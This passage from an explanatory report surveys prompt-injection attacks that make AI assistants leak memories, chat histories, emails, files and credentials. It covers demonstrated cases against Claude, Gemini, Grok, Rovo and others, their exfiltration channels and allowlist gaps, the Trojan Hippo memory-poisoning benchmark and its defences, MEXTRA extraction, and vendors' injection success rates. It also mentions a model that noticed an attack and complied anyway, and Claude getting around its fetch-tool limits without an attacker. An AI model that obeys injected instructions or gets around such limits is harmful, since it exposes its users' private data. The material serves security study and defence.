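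This lets users switch providers even if their old one never built an export for memories. The result is less complete than an archive. The old assistant writes the list and may leave things out or get them wrong, and Anthropic calls its import feature experimental. A thief might not mind the gaps, since a page of notes on someone's job, family and plans is much quicker to use than thousands of old messages.

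An attacker would still need an outgoing channel to get the list, but the import features make it harder for an assistant to defend itself by treating requests for all its memories as suspicious. Two large AI companies now tell customers to make such requests, so the wording is little help in working out whether the user or an attacker wrote one.

Google's import feature is unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Its Data Portability API is available only in countries from that group, so no country has both. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models.

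### A shared format and transfers through MCP

AI companies have no common format for exported conversations, which makes the exports harder to reuse. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* describes a schema, or standard data structure, that covers a conversation's messages, context and metadata. The organisation worked with the AI company Inflection to develop a data model for conversation histories. Memories and the other data that agents use to adapt to a person are harder to standardise, because companies store them in different parts of their systems.

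A shared format does not show whether the recipient is trustworthy. The Data Transfer Initiative wants both companies in a direct transfer to vet each other's security, privacy and authentication practices. In March 2026, its *A turning point for AI portability* said that these checks were still missing for AI data and that direct transfers, with few exceptions, were still a work in progress. Such vetting also cannot cover a user who copies a list of memories from one chat window to another, because the old provider never learns where the list goes.

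MCP, the protocol that connects agents to outside tools, could make direct transfers easier. In September, the Data Transfer Initiative suggested that a user could connect an agent to the MCP servers of two services and tell it to copy the user's data from one to the other. It noted that some companies already let agents manage personal data through MCP, but warned that this could give the AI provider access to the data and that prompt injection could lead an agent to mishandle it.

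A transfer like this would give the agent direct access to data that it can now reach mainly through a browser. The task would require sending private data to another company, so closing the outgoing channel would prevent the transfer. The password prompts, emailed links and delays on today's settings pages would not automatically apply, and the developers of each MCP server would have to decide what to replace them with.

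## Demonstrated thefts from deployed assistants

Security researchers have repeatedly made commercial AI assistants send private data to servers the researchers controlled. In these demonstrations, the researchers generally play both attacker and victim, and none of the reports below describes a theft from an unsuspecting user. The table lists the cases with the fullest public accounts. Its last column gives the latest reported status, which for some cases is months old.

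| Assistant and date | Data reached | What the user did | Outgoing channel | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, September 2025 | Saved information and location | Visited a malicious site, then chatted with Gemini | A link in the reply, or a web page request | Fixed |
| Superhuman, an email app, January 2026 | Contents of dozens of emails | Asked for a summary of recent mail | Image request to a trusted domain | Fixed |
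| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Any files the agent could see | Gave the agent access to files | Upload to Anthropic's own file service | No fix reported |
| Claude, March 2026 | Past conversations and memories | Followed a link and sent a pre-filled message | Upload to Anthropic's own file service | Injection flaw fixed; two other flaws open in May |
| Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Download links for OneDrive files | Opened a message from the agent | Image request from the message | No fix reported |
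| Claude, July 2026 | Name, home city and employer | Had Claude open a web page | Web page requests | Fixed |
| Atlassian Rovo, August 2026 | Work tickets and documents | Uploaded a file and asked for help with tickets | Web page request | Open at publication |
| Grok, August 2026 | Name, rough location, subscription tier and prompts from the current chat | Asked for a summary of a web page | Web page request | Still worked on 19 August |

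### Claude's memory and its rule on web addresses

Of these cases, Ayush Paul's *The Memory Heist* (2026) comes closest to the theft of a memory profile. Paul, a developer, attacked his own account in the ordinary Claude chat app, using only its built-in tools. Claude opened a website that Paul controlled, and by the time it finished replying, Paul's server had recorded his full name, home city and employer. Nothing in the conversation showed that anything had gone wrong.

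Paul points out that even three facts like these can answer security questions, and that a fuller profile could help with impersonation or blackmail.

Claude can search past chats and also draws on a summary of them, according to Paul. Once a day, an automatic process condenses recent conversations into a few paragraphs about the user, which Claude receives at the start of every new chat. The summary is the easier target because Claude already has it. An attacker can extract facts from it without triggering a chat search, so the user would not see the tool call that normally accompanies one.

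Paul still needed an outgoing channel. Claude's tool for opening web pages can only read them, but a hijacked agent could still pass data to a site's owner by putting it into the address it requests. Anthropic had foreseen this, and its software let Claude open an address only under one of three conditions:

- the user had given the address in a message
- a web search had returned it
- a page that Claude had already opened linked to it

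Ordinary code enforced this rule, so it applied even when an attacker had fooled the model. When Paul asked Claude to open an address containing Paul's name, the request failed.

The gap was in the condition about links, which Anthropic had included so that Claude could move around a website as a person does. A site's owner decides what its pages link to, so although Claude could not compose an address, it could choose among addresses that Paul had supplied, and Paul could see which ones it chose. Each choice reveals only a little information, so this method is better suited to extracting a name or a city than a year of conversations.

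Simple injections were unreliable, and Claude treated several of Paul's cover stories as suspicious before one worked. The site showed its instructions only to Claude, so a person checking the same page would not have seen them.

Anthropic fixed the gap by removing the condition about links, according to Willison's *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (2026), published six days after Paul's report. Claude could then open only addresses that the user had supplied or a search had returned. Anthropic paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem itself.

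The repair makes Claude somewhat less useful. If the mortgage page from the earlier example links to a lender's table of rates, Claude cannot open the table unless the user pastes in its address or Claude finds it through a search.

The condition about links had been public for ten months. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* records that in September 2025 Anthropic's documentation already listed addresses from fetched pages among those Claude could open. Willison, an expert on this kind of attack, read the rule and tested it in the chat app that month, but missed the gap. He concluded that nobody could use the tool for exfiltration because Claude could not open addresses it had made up.

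Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation for Claude developers warned of a "residual risk". It suggested that developers worried about data theft switch the tool off, restrict it to sites they know are safe, or cap the number of requests, which was unlimited by default.

The remaining conditions have weaknesses too. Willison noted in 2025 that many applications paste outside text into the message labelled as the user's, so an address in that text counts as one the user supplied. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had got around limits in its fetch tool with no attacker involved.

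### Past conversations, saved details and live chats

Elad Luz's *Claudy Day* (2026), published by the security firm Oasis Security a few months before Paul's report, describes a way to take the contents of past conversations as well as short facts. The attack combined three flaws and worked against a new Claude chat with no outside services connected.

One flaw involved links that open Claude with a message already typed. An attacker could hide extra instructions in the message, and Claude followed them when the user pressed Enter. Claude could then search the user's past conversations, save what it found in a file and upload the file to the attacker's Anthropic account. Another flaw let an attacker disguise the link behind a search advert that displayed a genuine Anthropic address.

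The hidden instructions reached Claude as part of the user's own message, so training it to give the user's words more weight could not help.

An attacker would not need to know what the history contained. Luz describes how Claude could build a profile of the user, extract chats on a chosen subject such as a merger or a medical concern, or identify sensitive material without being told what to look for. A thief who obtained a full archive would have to sort it afterwards. Luz does not say how much data the firm extracted in its tests.

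Anthropic fixed the injection flaw before Oasis published its report in March. According to the report's 27 May update, Anthropic was still working on the other two flaws, including the upload route.

Google's Gemini had earlier leaked short personal details, much as Claude did in Paul's test. In September 2025, Tenable's *The Trifecta* described three flaws in Gemini products. Two exposed a user's location and "saved information", the facts Gemini remembers about them. The third let an attacker put a phishing link into summaries from an assistant for managing cloud software.

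One flaw that exposed personal data was in a feature that tailored Gemini's answers to the user's search history. A malicious website could add searches to that history, and Gemini later treated the text of those searches as instructions. The user had to visit the site and then use Gemini, but didn't have to ask Gemini about the site. In this version of the attack, the attacker received the data only if the user clicked a link in Gemini's reply.

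The other flaw didn't need that click. Google already filtered images and links in Gemini's replies because attackers had used both to send data out, so Tenable, a security company, used Gemini's tool for opening web pages instead. Gemini rejected an early attempt as suspicious, but a later one sent a mock victim's saved information to Tenable's server. Gemini itself had put the private data into a web address, which Anthropic's rule would have prevented Claude from doing.

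Google had fixed all three flaws by the time Tenable published. It withdrew the personalisation model that Tenable had attacked, stopped showing clickable links in log summaries and changed the browsing tool to prevent this kind of exfiltration.

In August 2026, the security firm Adversa AI demonstrated a leak from xAI's chatbot Grok. A user asked Grok to summarise a web page containing disguised instructions, which Grok unpacked with its own tools and then trusted. According to Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History*, Grok sent out the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and prompts from the current conversation.

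The Grok demonstration exposed the conversation in progress but did not extend to older chats. Someone who had discussed a medical test earlier in the same chat could have had those messages stolen. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, lists "chat histories" among the leaked data, but Gridinsoft's more detailed account mentions only the current conversation.

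Adversa told xAI about the problem on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported on 20 August that Grok was still leaking data.

### Passwords and connected accounts

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that in June 2026 the security firm LayerX also got several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to bypass their guardrails and leak credentials. Ars Technica reported that in August another team described an attack on the enterprise version of Microsoft 365 Copilot that took a password from the user's inbox.

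Those attacks targeted login details, not memories or chat history, but they also matter for export security because a password check on an export page is only useful if the agent cannot find the password in data it can already read.

The security firm PromptArmor has tested other OpenAI products. Its *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* lists earlier attacks on data connected to OpenAI's Codex agent and on OpenAI's API logs. Both attacks used images to send data out.

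An attacker may not need prompt injection. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the firm Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, that let any other extension in the same browser make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Claude for Chrome waited for a click before starting certain built-in tasks but did not check that the click came from the user.

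The click was supposed to show the user's intent. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical if the user had let Claude act without asking, because Claude would then read the data silently. The finding concerns access to private data, and a complete theft would also require a way to send the data out.

### Files and mailboxes taken in bulk

Agents that handle email and files can already reach large amounts of data in their normal work. In January 2026, PromptArmor demonstrated this with Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant. The user asked for a summary of recent mail, which included a message with hidden instructions. According to Willison, the assistant then sent the attacker content from dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical information.

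The user had only asked for a summary. Superhuman restricted where the app could load images from, but one of the permitted Google domains also hosted a service that could store incoming data. The company treated the report as a high-priority incident and issued a fix.

Two days later, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) described a similar weakness in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files. By default, Cowork could send web traffic only to approved domains, but these included Anthropic's own servers, which offer a file-upload interface. PromptArmor made the agent upload any files it could see to an attacker-controlled account.

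The data went to a trusted company, where the attacker could retrieve it. A list of approved domains limits which companies' servers may receive data, but not which of their customers may collect it. This resembles the case in the *DelegateGuard* proof described earlier, in which data leaks through an authorised destination that outsiders can see.

In 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had already described data theft by this upload route, through Anthropic's file interface, soon after Claude's code tool gained network access. Oasis then used the same route in its March 2026 attack on past conversations. Researchers had now published three demonstrations of theft through Anthropic's upload service, involving different products and kinds of data. Anthropic may find the route hard to close because its own products contact its servers for legitimate reasons.

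Other companies' lists of approved sites have also had gaps. In September 2025, Noma Security and Sasi Levi showed that Salesforce's Agentforce could leak the email addresses of sales contacts. Salesforce's list of trusted image sources still included an expired domain, which the researchers registered. Salesforce corrected the list and added a control to stop its agent from producing links to untrusted sites. Two months later, PromptArmor found that the default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public service that lets anyone record incoming web requests. Google had listed data exfiltration as a known issue it was working to fix.

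A list of approved destinations can therefore fail because a permitted service accepts data from anybody or because a permitted address gets a new owner, and neither problem is obvious from the list itself.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had an exception that let the agent email its own user without asking for approval. These emails could load images from outside servers, so opening one could send data to an attacker. Willison described the problem in May 2026 and pointed out that OneDrive can create pre-authenticated links. If the agent leaked one, an attacker could download the file without logging in.

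An agent can leak a file of any size by sending a link of perhaps a hundred characters, so limiting how much data it can send gives little protection. In his summary of the Copilot Cowork case, Willison doesn't mention a response from Microsoft or how many files the demonstration reached.

PromptArmor showed that Rovo, an Atlassian agent, could leak a company's internal records. Rovo works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks as "tickets", and Confluence, which stores shared documents. In the demonstration, the user uploaded a file containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo sent tickets and Confluence documents to the attacker's website without asking for approval. PromptArmor says the same method could reach data in other services connected to Rovo, but does not say how many records Rovo sent.

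Unlike Claude, Rovo had no protection against opening an address the agent had composed itself. An organisation could switch off web search, but this did not stop the attack because Rovo kept the tool for opening pages. An administrator who switched off web search could reasonably, but wrongly, have believed that the agent could no longer send data out.

When the user reopened the chat later, it showed Rovo's suggested changes to the tickets but no evidence of the theft. PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May. More than two months later, Atlassian had given the report a case number but no further information. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings.

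### Formal export tools

In these demonstrations, the agents took data through tools they used for ordinary work, such as search, email and file access. None of them used a formal export tool, such as Google's Takeout or the data exports for ChatGPT and Claude, or a server-to-server portability interface. Researchers have published many more attacks than these, so one involving an export tool may exist.

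The nearest case is an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser by the security team at Brave, a rival browser company. In October 2025, the team showed that Comet could take instructions from text in a screenshot, even text invisible to a person. When the user asked about the screenshot, Comet opened the user's Perplexity account page, read the email address there and sent it to an outside site, according to Willison.

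Brave's team also tested Fellou, another AI browser. When told only to visit a web page, Fellou opened the user's Gmail and sent out the title of a recent email. Willison could not tell from Brave's report whether either company had fixed the problem.

The Comet attack shows that a hijacked browser agent could use its user's login to open a page of account data, though the attack obtained only a single email address. Neither of Brave's demonstrations stole a data export, which would require the agent to request the archive, pass any identity check, obtain the finished file and get it to the attacker.

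The delays and password checks on some export pages may partly explain why these researchers used other routes. They also had easier targets, since an assistant can search old chats or read email immediately. Attacking those tools is enough to show that an agent is vulnerable, so researchers have little need to spend more time on an export page.

The absence of reports about export tools would be some evidence that the checks work if researchers tried the tools and the checks stopped them, but not if they never tried. The published cases do not show which happened.

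### What individual cases can establish

A successful demonstration shows that an attack was possible against a particular product on a particular date. A vendor's response can strengthen that evidence, as when Google changed its products in response to Tenable's findings and Anthropic removed the condition that Paul had exploited. The available evidence for Rovo is PromptArmor's own account. The three articles about Grok all describe Adversa's research, so they do not independently confirm it.

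Some of the firms behind these reports have a commercial interest in the subject. Oasis, for example, sells products for managing AI agents' access and advertises them in its report. Anthropic's fix supports Oasis's findings, but the commercial interest is a reason to separate what a firm demonstrated from what it says an attacker could do. Oasis attacked a basic Claude session, but its warnings also cover connected business tools.

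A fix usually closes only the route the researchers used, as the repeated attacks through Anthropic's file interface show. Companies also differ on what needs fixing. In 2025, the security firm Zenity reported that a support ticket could make the coding tool Cursor leak a developer's access token. Cursor called this a known issue and advised users to review the tools they connect. A researcher who reported that Antigravity could leak data through images said Google had classified this as intended behaviour.

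Demonstrations give little indication of how often criminals use these methods. Victims may not notice a theft, since the attacks on Claude and Rovo left conversations that looked normal. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that no data has been stolen.

Readers also can't tell from a single success how many attempts an attacker would need. Paul and Tenable both describe failed attempts before the one that worked, but researchers have less reason to publish a project that only failed. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) is a rare exception. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked.

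The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with brief instructions not to reveal secrets or obey commands in emails. Irarrázaval became less worried about prompt injection after seeing the result, but suspected that a smaller or less capable model would have done worse.

The assistant was also easier to defend in the public challenge than it would be in an ordinary mailbox. At first, it handled emails in batches, and obvious attacks made it more likely to treat later messages as attacks too. After about 500 emails, it wrote that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Irarrázaval then had it process each email separately. The assistant could send replies, but Irarrázaval had told it not to, so most senders got no response they could use to improve their next attempt.

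## What controlled experiments measure

A single demonstration like Paul's cannot show how often an attack works. To measure that, researchers fix the model, tools, memory and type of attack, repeat the test many times, and count the runs in which the attacker succeeds. The attack success rate depends on all of those choices, so two studies can report very different rates and both be right.

### How a benchmark scores an agent

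*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, as the most widely adopted benchmark for prompt injection. AgentDojo simulates an office suite, a bank, a Slack workspace and a travel service. An agent gets one of 97 routine tasks, such as paying a bill, and something it must read to complete the task contains an attacker's instruction. Pairing the tasks with different attackers' goals produces 629 test cases. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the money moved or the email went out.

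AgentDojo reports how often an agent completes its task with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. The completion rates reveal agents that are safe only because they do very little. An agent that refused to open any email would resist every attack sent by email, but it would also fail most of its office tasks.

Each AgentDojo test runs in a single session, so it cannot detect an instruction that an agent stores in one session and follows in a later one.

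### Instructions that wait in memory

Das and colleagues built their benchmark to measure this kind of delay in an attack they call Trojan Hippo. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. When the user asks an assistant to read the inbox, the instructions enter the assistant's long-term memory and stay there through many unrelated sessions. When the user later brings up a sensitive subject such as tax or health, the assistant retrieves the instructions and emails the user's message to the attacker.

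Das and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send email, and cannot edit the memory or impersonate the user, but who knows the assistant's system prompt, tools and memory design. This knowledge favours the attacker, though Das and colleagues argue that someone could learn much the same by building a copy of a public product.

An automated search wrote the attack emails, producing eight variants at a time for up to 40 rounds and keeping those that worked best. The researchers then tested the most successful email on cases not used in the search. There were four of these cases for each of five subjects, and each ran three times, so every success rate is based on 60 runs. A run counted as a success only if all the personal details in the user's message reached the attacker.

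The table gives the success rates without any defence, after 100 harmless sessions. The search optimised attacks against Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini. It was too expensive to run against the larger GPT-5, so the researchers tested that model with the attacks written for GPT-5-mini.

| Memory design | How it works | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, reused attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | The assistant keeps a list of notes and sees all of it every time | 85% | 15% | 5% |
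| Mem0 | A second model condenses conversations into short facts, and the assistant gets the most relevant ones | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Retrieval (RAG) | Software cuts old conversations into chunks and finds those that resemble the new message | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Sliding window | The assistant sees the full history until it runs out of room, then loses the oldest part | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| No memory | Nothing carries over between sessions | 5% | 0% | 0% |

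The near-zero rates in the last row show that the attack depends on memory. No design is safest for every model. An explicit list protected GPT-5-mini fairly well but did little for Gemini. The GPT-5 figures probably understate the risk, because an attacker who optimised against that model would likely do better.

For Gemini, the attack's success rate was high when the sensitive session came immediately after the malicious email, and it stayed high when 100 other sessions came between them. But success depended heavily on the order of those 100 sessions. When the researchers shuffled them 20 times for the sliding window, the attack succeeded every time in 14 orderings and much less often in the other six.

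In this experiment, the attacker hides instructions in the assistant's memory and uses them to steal the message the user is typing. The attacker doesn't try to extract the memory's contents. The rates therefore measure how reliably an attacker can use an assistant's memory to steal messages, not how easily an attacker could obtain everything the assistant remembers.

### What the defences cost

Das and colleagues tested four defences. The next table shows Gemini's results, with the attack success rate first and the assistant's usefulness second. Usefulness is the average success rate across seven kinds of ordinary task, such as recalling a fact from an earlier session or using stored facts to answer an email.

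| Defence | Explicit list | Mem0 | Retrieval | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 74% | 80% / 94% | 85% / 99% | 100% / 86% |
| Store only what the user wrote | Not applicable | 10% / 76% | 5% / 89% | 5% / 75% |
| Store nothing after reading the inbox | 0% / 54% | 5% / 66% | 5% / 71% | 0% / 57% |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 85% / 59% | 20% / 79% | 30% / 89% | Not applicable |
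| Block sending after contact with untrusted content | 0% / 51% | 0% / 65% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 57% |

Limiting the length of memories was the weakest defence, because some attacks were short enough to fit. Combining the limit with an explicit list made Gemini less useful without stopping any more attacks than the list alone.

For the retrieval design, two very different defences left the assistant with the same average usefulness of 71%. One blocked outgoing mail, so an assistant that had read the inbox could no longer reply to it. The other stopped the assistant from storing anything after it read the inbox, so it could still reply but forgot what it had learned in those sessions. Someone who uses an assistant mainly to answer email would mind the first loss much more than the second.

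To make such losses visible, Das and colleagues also report the harmonic mean (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals), which is zero if any score is zero. An assistant that does six kinds of task perfectly and always fails at a seventh has an ordinary average of 86% but a harmonic mean of 0%. Gemini's harmonic mean was zero under both of those defences, with every memory design.

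The defence of storing only the user's words reduced task performance less overall, but with retrieval, Gemini's success at recalling its own earlier suggestions fell from 95% to 25%. With Mem0, the same defence improved performance on some email tasks by 42 percentage points, because the memory contained less of the assistant's own text.

The best defence depends on how people use their assistants, and no public dataset records this for assistants with both memory and email. Das and colleagues therefore created three hypothetical usage profiles. Retrieval did best in all three. For users who mostly want recall, it was combined with storing nothing after the assistant reads the inbox, and for heavy email users, with storing only the user's words.

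The last defence in the table is a form of information-flow control, which labels data by origin and sensitivity and uses ordinary code to enforce where each label may go. Das and colleagues prove that it stops this attack. Their rules are:

- a session becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory, and it stays tainted
- any memory saved during a tainted session is itself tainted
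- the software blocks all sending in a tainted session

For the attack to succeed, the assistant would have to send the user's message in an untainted session. But the instructions entered the memory after the assistant had read the inbox, so that memory was tainted, and retrieving it tainted the session. The attack therefore cannot succeed.

The proof holds no matter how easily injected instructions mislead the model, but only if the labels follow the data everywhere. It does not cover an assistant that copies tainted text into a memory labelled as clean or leaks information through the details of permitted tool calls.

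The other zeros in the table are measurements and are less certain. If an attack fails in every one of 60 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the 95% confidence level. The 60 runs here covered only 20 cases, each tested three times. If a case gives the same result every time, the upper limit rises to about 14%.

A low rate may also mean that the model never attempted the theft and so the defence was never tested. *PerMIT* (2026), a paper on a different memory defence, addresses this by adding a probe to the Trojan Hippo benchmark. The probe tries to use the email-sending tool directly, without waiting for the model to start the theft.

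### A trial with ten runs

Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes a much smaller test that the security researcher Johann Rehberger ran on a commercial product in April 2026. Rehberger opened a new Claude account, uploaded an image that contained misleading text, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to analyse it. In 5 of 10 runs, Claude saved false facts about the user, including a name, an age and a job. In every run, it either recognised a possible prompt injection or questioned whether to store the information.

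Ten runs support only a rough estimate. If they were independent, the true rate could lie between about 19% and 81%. All ten used the same image, so they show how much Claude's behaviour varies from run to run but not how it would respond to other images.

The result still shows that a model can detect an attack and comply anyway. A safeguard that relies on the model's suspicion would have failed in half of these runs.

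Rehberger planted facts in a trial that did not involve sending any data out, though false facts can mislead an assistant in later conversations. Trojan Hippo depends on stored instructions, which Rehberger found harder to plant in models like Opus. Anthropic also directs Claude never to save commands word for word when using the memory tool.

### Drawing stored records out of an agent

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known early study of theft from an agent's memory. Its attack, MEXTRA, uses only queries typed to the agent. The researchers tested it on a research agent that answers clinicians' questions about health records and on another that shops on a simulated website. Both agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and had 200 past requests in memory.

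For each new query, the health agent retrieved the four most similar past requests to use as examples, and the shopping agent retrieved three. The attacking queries asked for those examples in a form that suited the agent's normal output. After 30 queries, the researchers had obtained 50 of the health agent's 200 records and 26 of the shopping agent's.

The agents disclosed nearly all the records they retrieved. The health agent's 30 queries could have retrieved up to 120 different records, but the results overlapped so much that it retrieved only 55, of which it disclosed 50. The shopping agent retrieved 27 and disclosed 26. The main limit on the theft was how many different records the queries could retrieve, which depended on how the developers had set up the memory.

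| Memory setting | Change | Records taken from the health agent | Records taken from the shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent matches requests | By meaning → by spelling | 20 → 50 | 26 → 46 |
| Records retrieved per query | 1 → 5 | 8 → 59 | 11 → 32 |
| Records in memory | 50 → 500 | 31 → 59 | 18 → 34 |

Matching by edit distance (the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another) leaked more records than matching by meaning. Retrieving more records at a time also increased leakage. Agents with larger memories lost more records, and Wang and colleagues conclude that larger memories are riskier. However, the share of records lost fell as memory grew, from 62% to 12% for the health agent, because the attacker still had only 30 queries.

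An attacker who knew how the agent matched requests could also vary the queries more effectively. With 50 queries, such an attacker got the shopping agent to retrieve 84 different records rather than 35.

Low leakage sometimes reflected a weak model rather than good security. With Llama 3 70B, the shopping agent leaked only 17 records, but it often failed to produce usable output for attackers or users and completed just 8% of its ordinary shopping tasks, compared with around 40% with the GPT models.

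MEXTRA's main limitation is that all users of each agent shared one memory, so the attacker could be another user. The consumer assistants described earlier keep a separate memory for each account. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this separation would restrict what an attacker could reach.

Later researchers have looked for ways around that separation. In *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), the attacker controls a tool that the agent uses and injects prompts through it instead of typing queries. The experiment compares MEXTRA and two other extraction methods in this setting, using 200 user queries that invoke the tool. It measures what share of the stored records the attacker gets and how closely the copies match the originals. It also measures whether the agent still answers the user correctly, since a user who gets a good answer has little reason to suspect an attack.

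*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) extends the question to data that an agent can access but does not store, such as uploaded documents and database records. An attacker's request then succeeds only if the agent also chooses the right tool and fills in its inputs correctly. The same would apply to data behind an export interface.

### Developers' published rates

AI developers test their own models for prompt injection and publish some of the results. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules, and 97.13% of indirect ones. The indirect figure is the relevant one for hijacked agents, and it means 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded.

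TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect prompt injection attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 3.77% in August. Two smaller models in the same family, Terra and Luna, had slightly lower rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. These figures are the share of attacks that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability that a real user will lose data.

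Anthropic's results depended heavily on the safeguards around the model. In May 2026, the news site VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5% of the time when the model reasoned before acting and had no additional safeguards. With safeguards on, the rate fell to 0.5%. With safeguards on and reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. Rehberger also found that Claude models were easier to hijack when they reasoned first.

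The two companies' figures are hard to compare because Anthropic used an attacker that adapts its attempts, while OpenAI used attacks it already knew about. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, released in April, of 96.3%, down from 99.8% for the previous model, so robustness does not improve with every release. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticised Anthropic for placing a decline in injection resistance beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic's next version, Fable 5.1, was more robust.

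Success rates also depend on the attacker's skill. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and compared it with human testers in attacks on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. A developer who used only the human testers would have judged the same model far safer.

### From one exposure to many

A low success rate can still add up if an agent meets many attacks. Suppose each exposure succeeds with probability p, and the exposures are independent. The chance that one attack fails is 1 − p, so the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

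1 − (1 − p)^n

If exposures are independent, an agent that fails 1% of the time would have about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 exposures (1 − 0.99^100). At the 2.87% rate for GPT-6 Sol, the chance of at least one failure would reach even odds after 24 exposures. At the 0.5% rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards, that would take 139 exposures.

An exposure here means reading content that contains an attack about as effective as those in the test. Most web pages contain no such attack, so these numbers do not mean that an agent will probably be hijacked within its first 24 pages.

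The formula also fails when the exposures are not independent. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 79% after eight attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

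The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. An attacker soon succeeds in the easy ones and may never succeed in the rest. Suppose, in an extreme case, that an attack always works on one assistant in a hundred and never on the others. The average success rate is 1%, but a randomly chosen user who meets the attack 100 times still has a 1% chance of harm, rather than the 63% expected if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success.

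Dependence between attempts can also increase the risk. An attacker who sees which attempts come closest to succeeding can improve the next one, as the search in the Trojan Hippo study did. With persistent memory, one successful exposure can affect every later session until someone removes the stored instructions. Defences also change over time, as when the assistant in Irarrázaval's public challenge grew more suspicious.

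This is one reason to interpret the 6,000 failed attempts in that challenge cautiously. They were not independent trials of equally good attacks, so they don't show that the success rate is below about 0.05%, as 6,000 such failures would. Willison (2026), in *26th June 2026*, argued that they provide no guarantee against a better attacker. He was impressed by the progress in training but still advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

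Whether attack outcomes are independent matters less to an attacker with many targets. If an attack has an average success rate of 1% across a million agents, the expected number of successes is 10,000 either way. But because many of those agents run the same model, the actual number could be close to zero or much higher than 10,000.

### The missing export tool

The Trojan Hippo assistant had two tools for reading email and three for sending it, but no tool for exporting an account's data. MEXTRA obtained a few records per query, and Rehberger's trial only added memories. Other benchmarks may include a bulk-export tool, but none of these experiments did, so their success rates do not measure how often a hijacked agent could steal an archive.

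The real rate could be higher, because one export call can replace hundreds of searches, or lower, because an export from a settings page takes several steps. If an agent succeeded 85% of the time at each of four steps, independently, the theft would succeed 52% of the time. A model might also be more likely to refuse a request for a full archive than a request to forward one message.

Trojan Hippo Bench used the inbox to deliver the attack and counted the attack as successful when the assistant forwarded one message from the user. It did not test bulk theft, although one of its tools reads the entire inbox in a single call.

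An experiment could fill this gap with a simulated account containing invented records. The same agent could reach those records through an ordinary search tool in some runs and through an export page, with and without a password check, in others. Recording where each attempt failed would show whether the export page's checks stopped the theft or the model never tried to request the archive.

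## Abuse seen in the field, with and without AI

Businesses, pranksters and some criminals already place instructions for AI agents in web pages, links and server replies. The published evidence consists mostly of counts of these attempts and seldom shows whether an agent followed the instructions. Thefts through bulk export are much better documented, but in the best-known cases the thieves deceived employees or used stolen access tokens, without hijacking an AI agent.

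### Injection on the public web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, a public web archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage looked out of place, and checked the results by hand. A phrase search alone would have returned mostly articles about prompt injection.

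Many of the injections were pranks, requests to leave a site alone, or attempts to make assistants recommend a business. A small number were crude attempts to steal data. The example Google published looked like a site owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale.

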